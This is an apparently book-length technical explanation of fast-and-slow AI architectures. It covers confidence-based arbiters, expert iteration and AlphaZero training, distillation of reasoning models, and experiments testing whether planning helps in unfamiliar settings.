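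The slow solver in these tests compared the available moves using scores that the researchers had computed in advance by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) on the same grid, rather than by searching a model of the grid. The experiment therefore measures how well the module divides work on a familiar grid, not on a new one.

A second version of SOFAI uses a stronger check. It solves planning puzzles, which require finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as stacking blocks in a given order. Its fast solver is a language model trained on such puzzles. A program simulates the proposed plan and checks whether it reaches the goals, so the arbiter does not have to rely on the fast solver's confidence. Across six kinds of puzzle, the language model alone found correct plans 70.8% of the time, a planner called Fast Downward 76.2%, and the two together 84.3%.

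With a different planner, LPG, the planner alone and the combination both solved every problem. LPG took 0.66 seconds on average, while the "fast" language model took 2.21 and the combination 2.44. Trying the language model first did give the shortest possible plan more often, in 76.2% of the combination's plans against 45.5% of LPG's. The break-even rule needs measured running times, because a component labeled "fast" may be the slower one.

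### The System Switch experiments

Decision models answer a question in a single pass by giving a probability for each option, so they look well suited to confidence thresholds. Independent researcher Gianluca Bailo tested this in October 2026 with an agent that plays Doom, a first-person shooter. Every half second, the agent receives a text description of its surroundings and picks a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or heading for the exit.

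Bailo first compared models on 600 recorded situations from 42 games, counting an answer as correct if it matched a rule-based program's choice. Five of the untrained decision models had similar accuracy, between 0.54 and 0.60, but they differed widely in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

*AUROC* measures this separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if a model's right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and its wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

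AUROC is different from calibration. A model that is right 56% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.56 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it gives an arbiter no way to choose between cases. Halving a calibrated model's confidences ruins its calibration but leaves its AUROC unchanged. An arbiter that sends the least confident 30% of cases to the slow part needs only a good ranking, but one that uses the 0.80 threshold also needs calibration. Three of Bailo's models had average confidences of 0.31 to 0.42 although they were right about 59% of the time, so a threshold of 0.80 would have sent nearly everything to the slow part.

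Bailo then passed each model's least confident 30% of decisions to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a reasoning model that was right 69% of the time by itself.

| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy after passing on 30% | Gain over passing on a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
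| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

For the base version of Laya, passing a random 30% of cases to the slow part would give 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.60. Choosing those cases by confidence instead added 0.15. With the two most accurate models, choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random, and a designer who picked the fast part by accuracy alone would choose one of those two.

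The figure of 0.15 overstates the gain because Bailo picked the best model and the 30% rate on the same questions used to measure it. To correct for this, Bailo repeatedly split the games in half, chose the model and the rate on one half and measured the gain on the other. The gain over random deferral was then 0.13, or 0.08 when the fast models received the options in shuffled order. The combination did not reliably beat the reasoning model alone, but it came close to that model's accuracy with a fraction of the calls.

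Laya's confidence was useful for identifying the kinds of situation it handled badly, but not which of its answers within a kind were wrong. The model was right on 98% of the fights and on none of the situations where it should have headed for the exit, and its confidence was high in fights and low near exits. Among situations of the same kind, confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.52, about chance.

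The recorded questions also allowed the reasoning model unlimited time. It wrote about 1,300 tokens per decision, far too many for a game with two decisions a second. For live play, Bailo let the fast model make every decision and called the reasoning model in the background when a *gate* opened. The gate opened when the fast model had been unsure three times in a row, or when the player had stopped moving, kept failing to carry out commands, repeated one command for 15 seconds or found no new ground for 15 seconds. The game carried on while the reasoning model chose a command, which then overrode the fast model.

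Bailo played 33 three-minute games on one map, three for each of 11 versions of the agent. No version reached the exit. The table shows averages per game for some of the versions. Area covered is measured in map squares. In the versions with commitment, the agent kept to a plan until the plan succeeded, failed or had run for 45 seconds, or until the player took heavy damage.

| Version | Area covered | Doors opened | Deaths |
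|---|---|---|---|
| Laya typed-decisions, alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| With reasoning, no commitment | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| With reasoning and commitment | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Same gate, always "explore" | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Laya base, alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With reasoning and commitment | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| Same gate, always "explore" | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

The rows with a fixed "explore" command are the most informative. In those games, the agent used the same gate but no reasoning, and it covered at least as much ground and opened more doors than it did with reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from interrupting the fast model and sticking to a new course. Reasoning may have prevented some deaths, but with three games per version, the difference could be noise.

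Bailo's logs also show why the reasoning model did not help more. In three of the versions, all 25 failed plans stopped at a closed door. The prompt included the fact that some doors need keys, but the game's description did not indicate whether a door was locked. In 17 of the 25 cases the reasoning model concluded that it needed a key, and it tried opening the door only once. Its plans were also based on information that was typically 9 to 29 seconds old by the time they took effect.

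This is a small study by one person on one map, and the rule-based program that marked the answers never counted exploring as correct, although exploring was often the most useful action in live play. The link between AUROC and the gain from deferral is its best-supported result, since it held across nine models with the options in either order. The live games mainly show that an arbiter can call the slow part at sensible moments and still gain little from its answers.

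### When the fast part is confidently wrong

All these arbiters rely on predicting the fast part's mistakes, and in an unfamiliar setting that prediction can fail along with the fast part. On the evening the bridge closes, the commuter's policy still gives turning left a probability of 0.90. That is above the threshold of 0.80, so the arbiter accepts the turn and never runs the slow part, which might have found the detour.

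Average results can hide this. Suppose 2% of a machine's cases are unfamiliar, and the fast part is right on 97% of the familiar cases and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, with a confidence of 0.97 on all of them. The fast part's overall accuracy is still 95.5%. The arbiter never calls the slow part, so if the slow part would still be right 90% of the time, the machine loses an average of 10 × (0.90 − 0.20) − 1 = 6 points per unfamiliar case.

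Confidence can stay high after the situation changes, as it does in the rats that keep pressing for spoiled food. Under Daw and colleagues' rule, the cache controls a heavily trained rat because its estimates are more certain. That certainty comes from many pellets earned before the change, and spoiling the food somewhere else does not reduce it. Decision models have a similar weakness. Jev stayed confident after Sharma and colleagues deleted the fact that decided the answer. In Bailo's tests, shuffling the options lowered the AUROC of Laya's base version from 0.89 to 0.72 and halved its gain from deferral. Laya's confidence was useful because it was low for the kinds of situation that the model handled badly, but it may not be low for kinds that no one has tested.

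Designers can reduce the risk by adding triggers that do not depend on the fast part's confidence, such as SOFAI's risk aversion setting. At its highest value, no level of trust lets SOFAI accept a fast move without comparing it with the slow solver. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34% and cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path. But the comparison still uses rewards from past experience, so it could be wrong in a new grid.

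Calling the slow part on a random sample of cases can also reveal a change. If the arbiter randomly sends 2% of decisions to the slow part, regardless of confidence, the chance that it misses all of 100 affected decisions is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Random sampling can therefore catch an error that recurs every day, but it is unlikely to catch a single dangerous one.

Where possible, checking the answer itself is a stronger test, because it can catch a bad answer even when the fast system is confident in it. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) applies the SOFAI design to moving a robot past obstacles. A small network proposes a whole path, and the arbiter simulates it and accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. If the path fails and there is enough time, a slower planner takes over.

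But the simulation can miss obstacles if its map is wrong. If the commuter's map still showed the closed bridge as open, the usual route would pass the check. Slow planning could make the same mistake because it uses the same map.

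## Training the fast part on the slow part's results

When the slow part finds a better answer than the fast part's first guess, the system can keep that answer as a training example. With enough examples, the fast part learns to give similar answers in a single pass. Researchers call this *amortisation*, because it spreads the computation used for search during training over every later use. The improved fast part also gives the next search a better starting point, so each part can improve the other.

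### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called this loop *expert iteration*. They compared its neural network, the *apprentice*, to System 1 and its tree search, the *expert*, to System 2. Each round has four steps.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records which moves it prefers.
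3. The apprentice trains to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice to guide its search.

The gain from a round of training depends on how much the search improves on the network's guess and how much of that improvement the network learns.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. They first tested imitation by itself, training networks to copy a tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. One network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned what share of the simulations each move received. If the search splits its simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves, the first network learns that one move is right and the other wrong, while the second learns that they are about equally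 good.

Each network's top choice differed from the teacher's about 47% of the time, but the second network was 50 Elo points stronger, a lead that corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Its mistakes did less harm because it had learned which decisions mattered.

They then trained the second network on three more batches of 100,000 positions from its own games, so that it learned about the situations its play led to. On a small 9×9 board, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it was trained on, so one pass through the network was as good as 10,000 simulations.

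Using the network to guide the search produced a much larger gain. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one, whereas a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. As the loop continued, later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had more than six times as much time. Anthony and colleagues could not get a copy of a newer, stronger version of MoHex to test.

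### What AlphaZero's network learns from each game

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used a loop that its designers had developed independently. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the program plays against itself, searches before every move, and records three things for each position: the position *s*, the search's move probabilities π, and the eventual result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The probability of a move is proportional to its visit count in the search. (A temperature setting can sharpen these probabilities.)

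The network takes *s* and returns its own move probabilities **p** and an estimate *v* of the result. Training adjusts its parameters θ to lower this loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ πₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second trains it to match the search. The third discourages large parameters, and its constant *c* is separate from the one that controls exploration in the search.

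In the earlier example with two moves, the network gave move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but after 20 simulations the search had visited A 5 times and B 15 times. The target is therefore 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Suppose the network had estimated the position's value at 0.2 and the program went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is −(0.25 ln 0.8 + 0.75 ln 0.2) = 1.26. If training moved the network's probabilities to the target, the second term would fall to its minimum of 0.56. A new 20-simulation search from the same position would then visit B 19 times, so the next target for B would be 0.95.

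The search probabilities come from the network's estimates, so training on them alone could reinforce a mistake that the network and the search share. The rules of Go determine the result *z*, regardless of what the network estimated.

AlphaZero keeps this loop but predicts the expected result, which lets it handle draws. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win 55% of its test games against the best network so far before it could generate training games. AlphaZero drops this safeguard and always uses the latest network.

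### Strength with and without search

After 40 days and 29 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's designers measured how well its network played without lookahead, when it chose its most probable move each turn.

| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
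| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

Without search, the network played almost as well as the full program that had beaten the European champion. Search added 2,130 Elo points. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the network of another Go program, KataGo, at the level of a weak professional without search. Searching with 8 simulations per move added about 325 points, and 512 simulations added about 1,762, which would place it more than 600 points above the best human. From 8 to 512 simulations, each doubling added about 240 points.

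These gaps don't contradict the Hex result, because the Hex apprentice matched a search that had no network to guide it, while AlphaGo Zero's network was compared with a search that used that same network.

The training also does little to make the network play well without search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) found that AlphaZero played considerably worse without it. The paper's explanation is that the policy only has to be good enough for an average over many simulations to produce strong moves. The network's policy output can also pick a winning move while its value output predicts a loss.

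A designer who plans to remove the search after training should therefore test the network without it, while one who plans to keep the search can accept a weaker network as long as it still proposes the good moves.

### Compiling plans into a policy

LeCun (2022) proposed a similar loop for a machine that plans with a learned world model. The machine first plans a sequence of actions *ǎ*[0], …, *ǎ*[*T*] in Mode-2. It then adjusts its policy *A* to reduce *D*(*ǎ*[*t*], *A*(*s*[*t*])), which measures the difference between the planned action and the policy's action in the same state. Afterwards the policy can act by itself in Mode-1, or supply a first draft for the next Mode-2 plan. In a lecture that year, LeCun called this "compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1".

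Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, tested a similar idea on 30 hierarchical world models of the kind Zhang and colleagues introduced. Planning took about 97% of the running time on the longer tasks. They left the world models unchanged and trained small networks to propose whole plans, 32 at the top level and 16 at each level below. The world model predicts where each proposal leads, and the machine carries out the best one. This single round of comparisons replaces thousands of planning steps, although a short conventional search remains near the end of each task.

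Training lowered the distance to the goal that the world model predicted for these networks' best proposal, and a second loss term kept at least one proposal close to the actions in the training recordings. LeCun's policy would instead imitate the planner's answers. The table shows the results for two-level models.

| Task | Success with search | Success with proposals | Time with search | Time with proposals |
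|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 40.8% | 64.7% | 25.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Navigating four rooms | 83.3% | 100.0% | 45.1 s | 2.9 s |
| AntMaze | 45.3% | 78.7% | 78.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Moving a cube | 48.0% | 74.0% | 3.4 s | 1.2 s |

The proposals beat the search they replaced, apparently because the search exploited errors in the world model. On Push-T, the model's median predicted distance from the goal was 215.0 for the recorded expert's actions, 73.7 for the best proposals and only 16.9 for the search's plans. But the search's plans differed from the expert's actions much more than the proposals did, and they succeeded in 42.0% of 150 attempts, against 48.0% for the proposals, a difference too small to be conclusive. In another test, five extra steps of search cut the proposals' predicted distance from 73.7 to 23.2 but did not reliably improve success across two sets of tasks.

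### Turning written reasoning into direct answers

A reasoning model's slow work is text, so designers can train another model on that text or only on the answer at the end. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad et al., 2025) compared the two by training Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. One version learned from R1's full reasoning, and one learned only from the short response that follows the reasoning. A third learned from full reasoning on hard questions and short responses on the rest. The researchers counted a question as hard if R1 and a model that does not write long reasoning disagreed about the answer. They tested the student model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

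| What the student learned from | Instruction at test time | Correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses | Answer directly | 34.0% | 321 |
| Short responses | Think carefully | 32.4% | 541 |
| Full reasoning | Think carefully | 37.6% | 8,741 |
| Mixture by difficulty | Answer directly | 34.5% | 799 |
| Mixture by difficulty | Think carefully | 38.9% | 7,562 |

Before any of this training, the student scored 29.0%. Training on short responses therefore gave it more than half of the gain from training on full reasoning, with answers 27 times shorter. But when the student trained on short responses was told to think carefully, it wrote a little more and did no better. The student trained on the mixture could answer briefly or reason at length, and it needed full reasoning for only 36% of its training examples. Given time to think, it scored 1.3 points more than the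 student trained only on full reasoning, about twice the stated error of 0.6 to 0.7 points on each score. The student trained only on full reasoning could not answer briefly, and still averaged 5,134 tokens when told to answer directly.

This procedure is only half of the loop, because the student learns from the teacher but does not help the teacher produce better reasoning. In expert iteration, the improved model would generate the next round of reasoning, and a reliable check, such as the program that marked R1-Zero's mathematics, would select what the model learns from.

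*Program Distillation* (2026) describes a more extreme kind of compression, which turns a language model's reasoning into an ordinary program that runs without any model. The program needs almost no compute, but it can handle only the cases its code covers.

### A small world model and a large inference network

In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu use amortisation to argue for a different way of dividing the system. They say reasoning needs both knowledge about the world and *inference*, a way to work out answers from that knowledge, and they think the two need networks of different sizes.

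A world model should be compact because real observations are limited, and a large network can fit them in ways that fail on new cases. But inference needs a large network, because even a little knowledge can have very complicated consequences. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing at champion level takes a very large network. Bengio and Hu consider it a weakness that language models use a single network as both the world model and the means of inference.

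A large inference network normally needs a huge number of examples, but a world model can supply them. Suppose the commuter's map has 300 roads and 200 addresses, which gives 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible trips. Closing any one road gives about 12 million questions of the form "What is the best route from here to there if this road is closed?", and closing any two gives about 1.8 billion. A slow search on the map can answer each one. The 300 travel times may have taken years to collect, but the number of training questions depends only on the available computation. The network can therefore be very large without memorising a small set of examples.

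In this example, the fast part also learns about closures that have never happened. If its input includes the bridge closure, it can propose a detour at the petrol station without any search. AlphaZero similarly gets its training games from the rules of chess and its own play.

However, the imagined examples add no information about the real world. If the map has the wrong time for Mill Lane, a network trained on a billion questions will learn that error thoroughly. Bengio and Hu's method prevents the inference network from overfitting, but the world model still has to learn from real data.

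Bengio and Hu also doubted that making language models larger would make them reliable, and pointed to tasks on which larger models did worse. Single-network reasoning models have improved greatly since then, as their scores on ARC show, so combining knowledge and inference in one network has been less of an obstacle to reasoning than Bengio and Hu suggested. Their argument about training examples does not depend on that prediction.

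Their own method for training the inference network is the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet. It builds an answer, such as a molecule, one piece at a time, and learns to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to its score. If three routes have scores of 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet would learn to choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would learn to choose the first route every time.

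The name comes from an analogy with water in pipes. Each route's score is the amount of water that must come out at its end. If turning left leads to the routes with scores of 6 and 1, and turning right leads to the one with a score of 3, then 7 units must flow left and 3 right. The network therefore turns left with probability 0.7, then takes the route with a score of 6 with probability 6/7, which gives that route a probability of 0.6 overall. Training adjusts the flows until the amount entering every junction equals the amount leaving it.

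Sampling several answers is useful when the evidence does not settle a question. For example, observations of rain and umbrellas alone cannot show which causes the other. Researchers have used GFlowNets to sample causal graphs in proportion to their plausibility given the data, so a planner can check whether its plan would work under each sampled graph.

Bengio kept much of this design in later work on AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Both parts represent uncertainty. The main change is that the system is not an agent. It has no goals to pursue in the world and answers with probabilities. If asked about the drive home, it would estimate the chance that Mill Lane is clear and leave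 the choice of route to the driver. They also suggested using the system as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

### Inheriting the world model's errors

Training on search results cannot make the fast part better informed than the world model behind the search. Li, Zhou and colleagues write that their method "cannot repair model errors". On Push-T, the four-level world models took top-level steps so long that they missed the moments when the agent touched the block. No planner succeeded on more than 1.2% of tasks, with or without the trained proposals.

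A search also selects plans that the model is wrong about, so a policy that imitates the search's choices would learn from an unusually bad sample of the model's errors. Training the policy to stay close to recorded actions reduces this risk. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' test, removing this part of the training lowered success from 48.0% to 42.7%, again too small a difference to be conclusive. However, a policy trained this way may avoid a good action because nobody recorded it.

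Errors are also harder to notice after compression, because a policy that only outputs "turn right" makes no prediction to check. In LeCun's design, while the policy acts in Mode-1, the machine can also use the world model to predict one step ahead, then correct the model using the difference between the prediction and the next observation. This requires one prediction per action instead of a full search. The policy would then need retraining on plans from the corrected model.

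### What a compressed habit loses

Search can respond to a fact that was missing during training, as long as the world model includes it. A policy trained to reproduce the search's answers may lack this ability, and evidence from several tests suggests that something is lost.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) studies a chess network that learned to imitate the search of Leela Chess Zero, a program built on AlphaZero's design. Such networks are strong even without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only a Leela network passed a rating of 2,600 on the online chess site Lichess. That is far above most amateurs, though online ratings tend to be higher than tournament ratings.

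Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games also came from a player that did search, so they contain few of the positions that one playing without search reaches.

When the network failed a tactical puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further on games it played against itself without search. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After about 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on puzzles and from 77% to 81% on mates in four, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Without the penalty, the network settled on a single opening line, and its chance of playing out a forced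 mate in five fell to 7% of the original figure. Another version trained only on puzzles solved more of them but lost about 260 Elo points. Further training can recover some of the skill lost in imitation, but it can also make the policy narrower.

In the robot experiments, a small amount of search improved results substantially. Li, Zhou and colleagues reached 48.0% success on Push-T when they used the world model to choose among 32 proposals, but 18.7% when they used only one proposal. Averaging all 32 gave 28.0%, because the average of two good paths around an obstacle can run into it. The one-proposal test is somewhat unfair, since the network had learned to spread its proposals across different plans. A policy trained to give a single answer might do better.

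Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, favour compressing slow reasoning into fast networks, but warn that such networks are often over-confident when conditions differ from those in training.

All these machine tests kept the rules and goals that the networks had trained on. The closest test of a change comes from the heavily trained rats described earlier, which kept pressing the lever for spoiled food. A comparable machine experiment would train a driving policy on planned routes, close a road, and then test the policy alone, with search on the old map, and with search on a corrected map. If only search on the corrected map found the detour, that would show that the machine had lost its flexibility through compression and that keeping the slow part available would restore it.

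## Testing the system in unfamiliar settings

Closing one road would show how a self-driving system handles one kind of change. The system could cope with that change and still fail when the streets look different or the trip gets longer. In a fair test, researchers therefore specify what is new about the cases and compare two versions of the system that differ only in whether the slow reasoning runs.

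### Four kinds of novelty

| What is new | Example for the commuter | What the slow part needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Snow hides the road markings | Perception that still recognises the streets |
| Combination | The bridge closes on a snowy evening, after the commuter has met each event separately | Separate knowledge of each event that it can put together |
| Difficulty | A trip has 20 junctions, after practice on trips with ten | Enough time, and predictions that stay accurate over more steps |
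| Rules | The city makes Mill Lane one-way | News of the change, or a way to discover it |

Search should help least with changes in appearance, because it starts from the perception module's estimate of the current state. If the machine mistakes the snowy petrol station for another corner, it will plan a good route from the wrong place. Search can help more with harder cases, but the number of options grows quickly. With three possible turns at each junction, ten junctions give 59,049 routes and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

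A rule change can alter what actions do or what counts as success. For a navigation system, a street might become one-way, or the driver might start to prefer the cheapest route to the fastest. Researchers have to state whether they told the system about the change. A system that is told about the one-way street can update its map and plan a route before the trip, while one that first encounters the sign at the junction must also detect that its map is wrong.

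More training data makes some of these cases familiar but cannot cover them all. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that real life always contains rare cases that no dataset includes, and that it keeps changing. They also distinguish model-free learning, which optimises during training and compiles the result into a policy, from planning, which optimises when the machine has to act. Because of this difference, we would expect planning to help in new settings, but they report no experiments on it.

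### Measuring the drop

Proponents claim that the slow part makes a system lose less when the setting changes. Suppose a system gets these invented results.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part off | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Slow part on | 95% | 75% | 20 points |

Here the slow part halves the drop. If it had raised the score on unfamiliar cases only to 55%, it would have added five points everywhere and left the drop at 40. That would improve the system but not support the claim about unfamiliar settings. The results should include both scores because the drop alone can mislead. For example, a system that solves 10% of familiar cases and 8% of unfamiliar ones loses only two points.

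The comparison combines four scores, so chance affects it more than it affects any single score. The 20-point difference between the drops has a standard error of about 7.6 points with 100 separate cases per score, and about 2.4 points with 1,000. Many of the robot experiments described earlier used far fewer cases.

Turning off a system's slow search at test time measures only what search adds at that moment, because a network trained on search results keeps some of the benefit. Measuring the whole contribution of search requires a comparison with a system that never used it. Both systems should have the same training data.

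The slow part also uses more computation, which may explain some of its advantage. The version without it can use the same amount of computation in another way, such as producing many quick answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made this kind of comparison by giving thinking and non-thinking versions of models the same token budget and counting a problem as solved if any attempt within the budget was right. The two did about equally well on an older set of mathematics problems.

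Test cases may also be less new than they look. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better on the 2025 exam. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data. Shojaee and colleagues therefore used puzzles whose size they could vary and a program that checks every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends the same kind of check. It also recommends plotting accuracy against difficulty instead of reporting a single average, which can hide the point at which a model stops working.

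### Where search helps MuZero

MuZero learns its own model of a game and can search it to choose moves during training, to produce the targets its network learns from, and to choose moves at test time. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions that used search for different combinations of these three purposes. They ran them on eight tasks, including Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and three simulated control problems. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

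| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Learning targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came before the test began. In a separate comparison on seven of the tasks, full MuZero beat agents that did not search at test time by a median of 7.4 points. Search at test time helped substantially only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum.

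Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and then tested them on a different kind of maze. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly when agents ran up to 125 simulations per move. Beyond that, scores fell sharply as the model's errors accumulated.

The agents then searched with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors. Search now helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the scores levelled off well below what an agent trained on the new mazes would reach. A perfect model was not enough because MuZero also relies on a learned policy to choose which moves to examine and a learned value estimate to score the positions where the search stops. An estimate learned on the old mazes can score positions in the new ones wrongly, even when the model predicts the moves leading to them correctly.

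Another of their tests shows how much the search depended on the policy. When they replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines all moves evenly, performance collapsed even with the simulator. They attribute this to poor value estimates for the positions that breadth-first search reaches through moves the policy would rarely choose.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search cannot make up for policy and value estimates that fail to carry over to a new setting, and that if the estimates do carry over, the agent may not need a model. Search can still help when the estimates are partly right. For example, the chess network described earlier often ranked the winning move second when it failed a puzzle, an error that search could correct. Hamrick and colleagues also used mostly deterministic, fully visible tasks, and trained each agent on only one of them.

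### New levels and new tasks

Hamrick's colleagues at DeepMind tested MuZero again on benchmarks built to measure performance in new settings (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*). The first benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels they had never seen. The maps and backgrounds changed, but walls still blocked the way and coins still earned points.

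For comparison, the team built a model-free agent with the same network and training set-up. It used Q-learning, which estimates each action's future reward directly. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, with no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but does not plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to predict its own future representations | 0.64 |

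In the middle rows, learning a model improved the network's representation of the game and added 0.09, and using the model to plan added a further 0.05. The largest gain came from training the model to learn more about the scene than reward alone requires. MuZero by itself tended to lose track of details such as where the enemies were. The extra training hardly helped when the agents had only 10 levels to learn from, but it helped a great deal with 100 or more.

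In the second benchmark, Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns either 10 or 45 tasks, such as pushing an object, and then attempts different tasks without further practice.

| | Q-learning | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 tasks: success on those tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% |
| Success on new tasks | 6.8% | 26.5% |
| Drop | 78.4 points | 71.1 points |
| Trained on 45 tasks: success on those tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% |
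| Success on new tasks | 10.8% | 17.7% |
| Drop | 45.1 points | 59.5 points |

MuZero did better than the other agent on new tasks in both versions, but its performance dropped less than the other agent's in one version and more in the other. These results favor MuZero as the more capable agent, but they are mixed evidence that planning protects against change, and both agents failed most of the time. After 10 million steps of practice on the new tasks, MuZero led 94.1% to 80.1% in the version with 10 training tasks and trailed 76.7% to 78.1% in the other.

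Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The model was trained on data from the old tasks, which may lack information needed for the new ones. An agent also has to learn what earns a reward in the new task, which it can't work out just from knowing how the arm moves.

### A planner that attends to a few objects

Goyal and Bengio argued that a world model should relate only a few variables at a time, so that irrelevant changes cannot disturb it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, including Bengio, built a planner on that idea in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent turns or steps forward in an 8×8 grid to reach a goal without touching lava. It treats each of the 64 cells as an object.

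To predict the effect of an action, it works as follows.

1. An attention mechanism picks the 8 objects that matter most for the action.
2. The world model predicts how those 8 will change.
3. The agent writes the changes back into the full set of 64 and leaves everything else as it was.

Relating 64 objects to one another takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons, while relating them to 8 takes 512. Before each move, the agent uses this model to simulate up to five steps, then takes the first action of the most promising path.

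In training, the agent started on the left or right edge with the goal on the opposite side. Each game had a new layout, and every free cell had a 35% chance of containing lava. For the test, the researchers rotated the layout 90 degrees, so the agent had to cross from top to bottom or bottom to top, and varied the share of lava from 25% to 55%. The rules stayed the same, and the agent could not learn during the test.

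In familiar layouts, the planner with limited attention, the same planner without the limit and a model-free agent all learned to solve the task, with no significant difference between them. In the turned layouts, the planner with limited attention did best at every level of difficulty. This is close to what the claim predicts, since the advantage appeared only when the setting changed. The ordering held over 20 training runs and in further tests with different movements, distracting colours and a key to fetch.

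Another agent used a model only during training, to generate extra experience for its policy. Even with a perfect model, it did not significantly beat the model-free agent in the turned layouts. Planning helped there only when done at the moment of action, unlike in Hamrick and colleagues' results on familiar tasks. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found that their value estimates transferred badly to the new layouts, where expanding search branches at random worked significantly better than following the highest estimates.

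The evidence comes only from small grid worlds where objects are already separated and the agent knows that each cell is one object. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later account of the project, limits the claim to "compatible unseen environments", meaning new layouts that follow the same rules.

### Planners against policies on robots

Robot experiments from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the uses that designers care about, but their comparisons are less controlled. The two-level V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded at placing a cup about as often as the trained policy π0.5-DROID and at placing a box more often, but the two systems had learned from different amounts of data and received their goals in different forms. With one score per system, it is also impossible to tell which lost more performance outside its training conditions.

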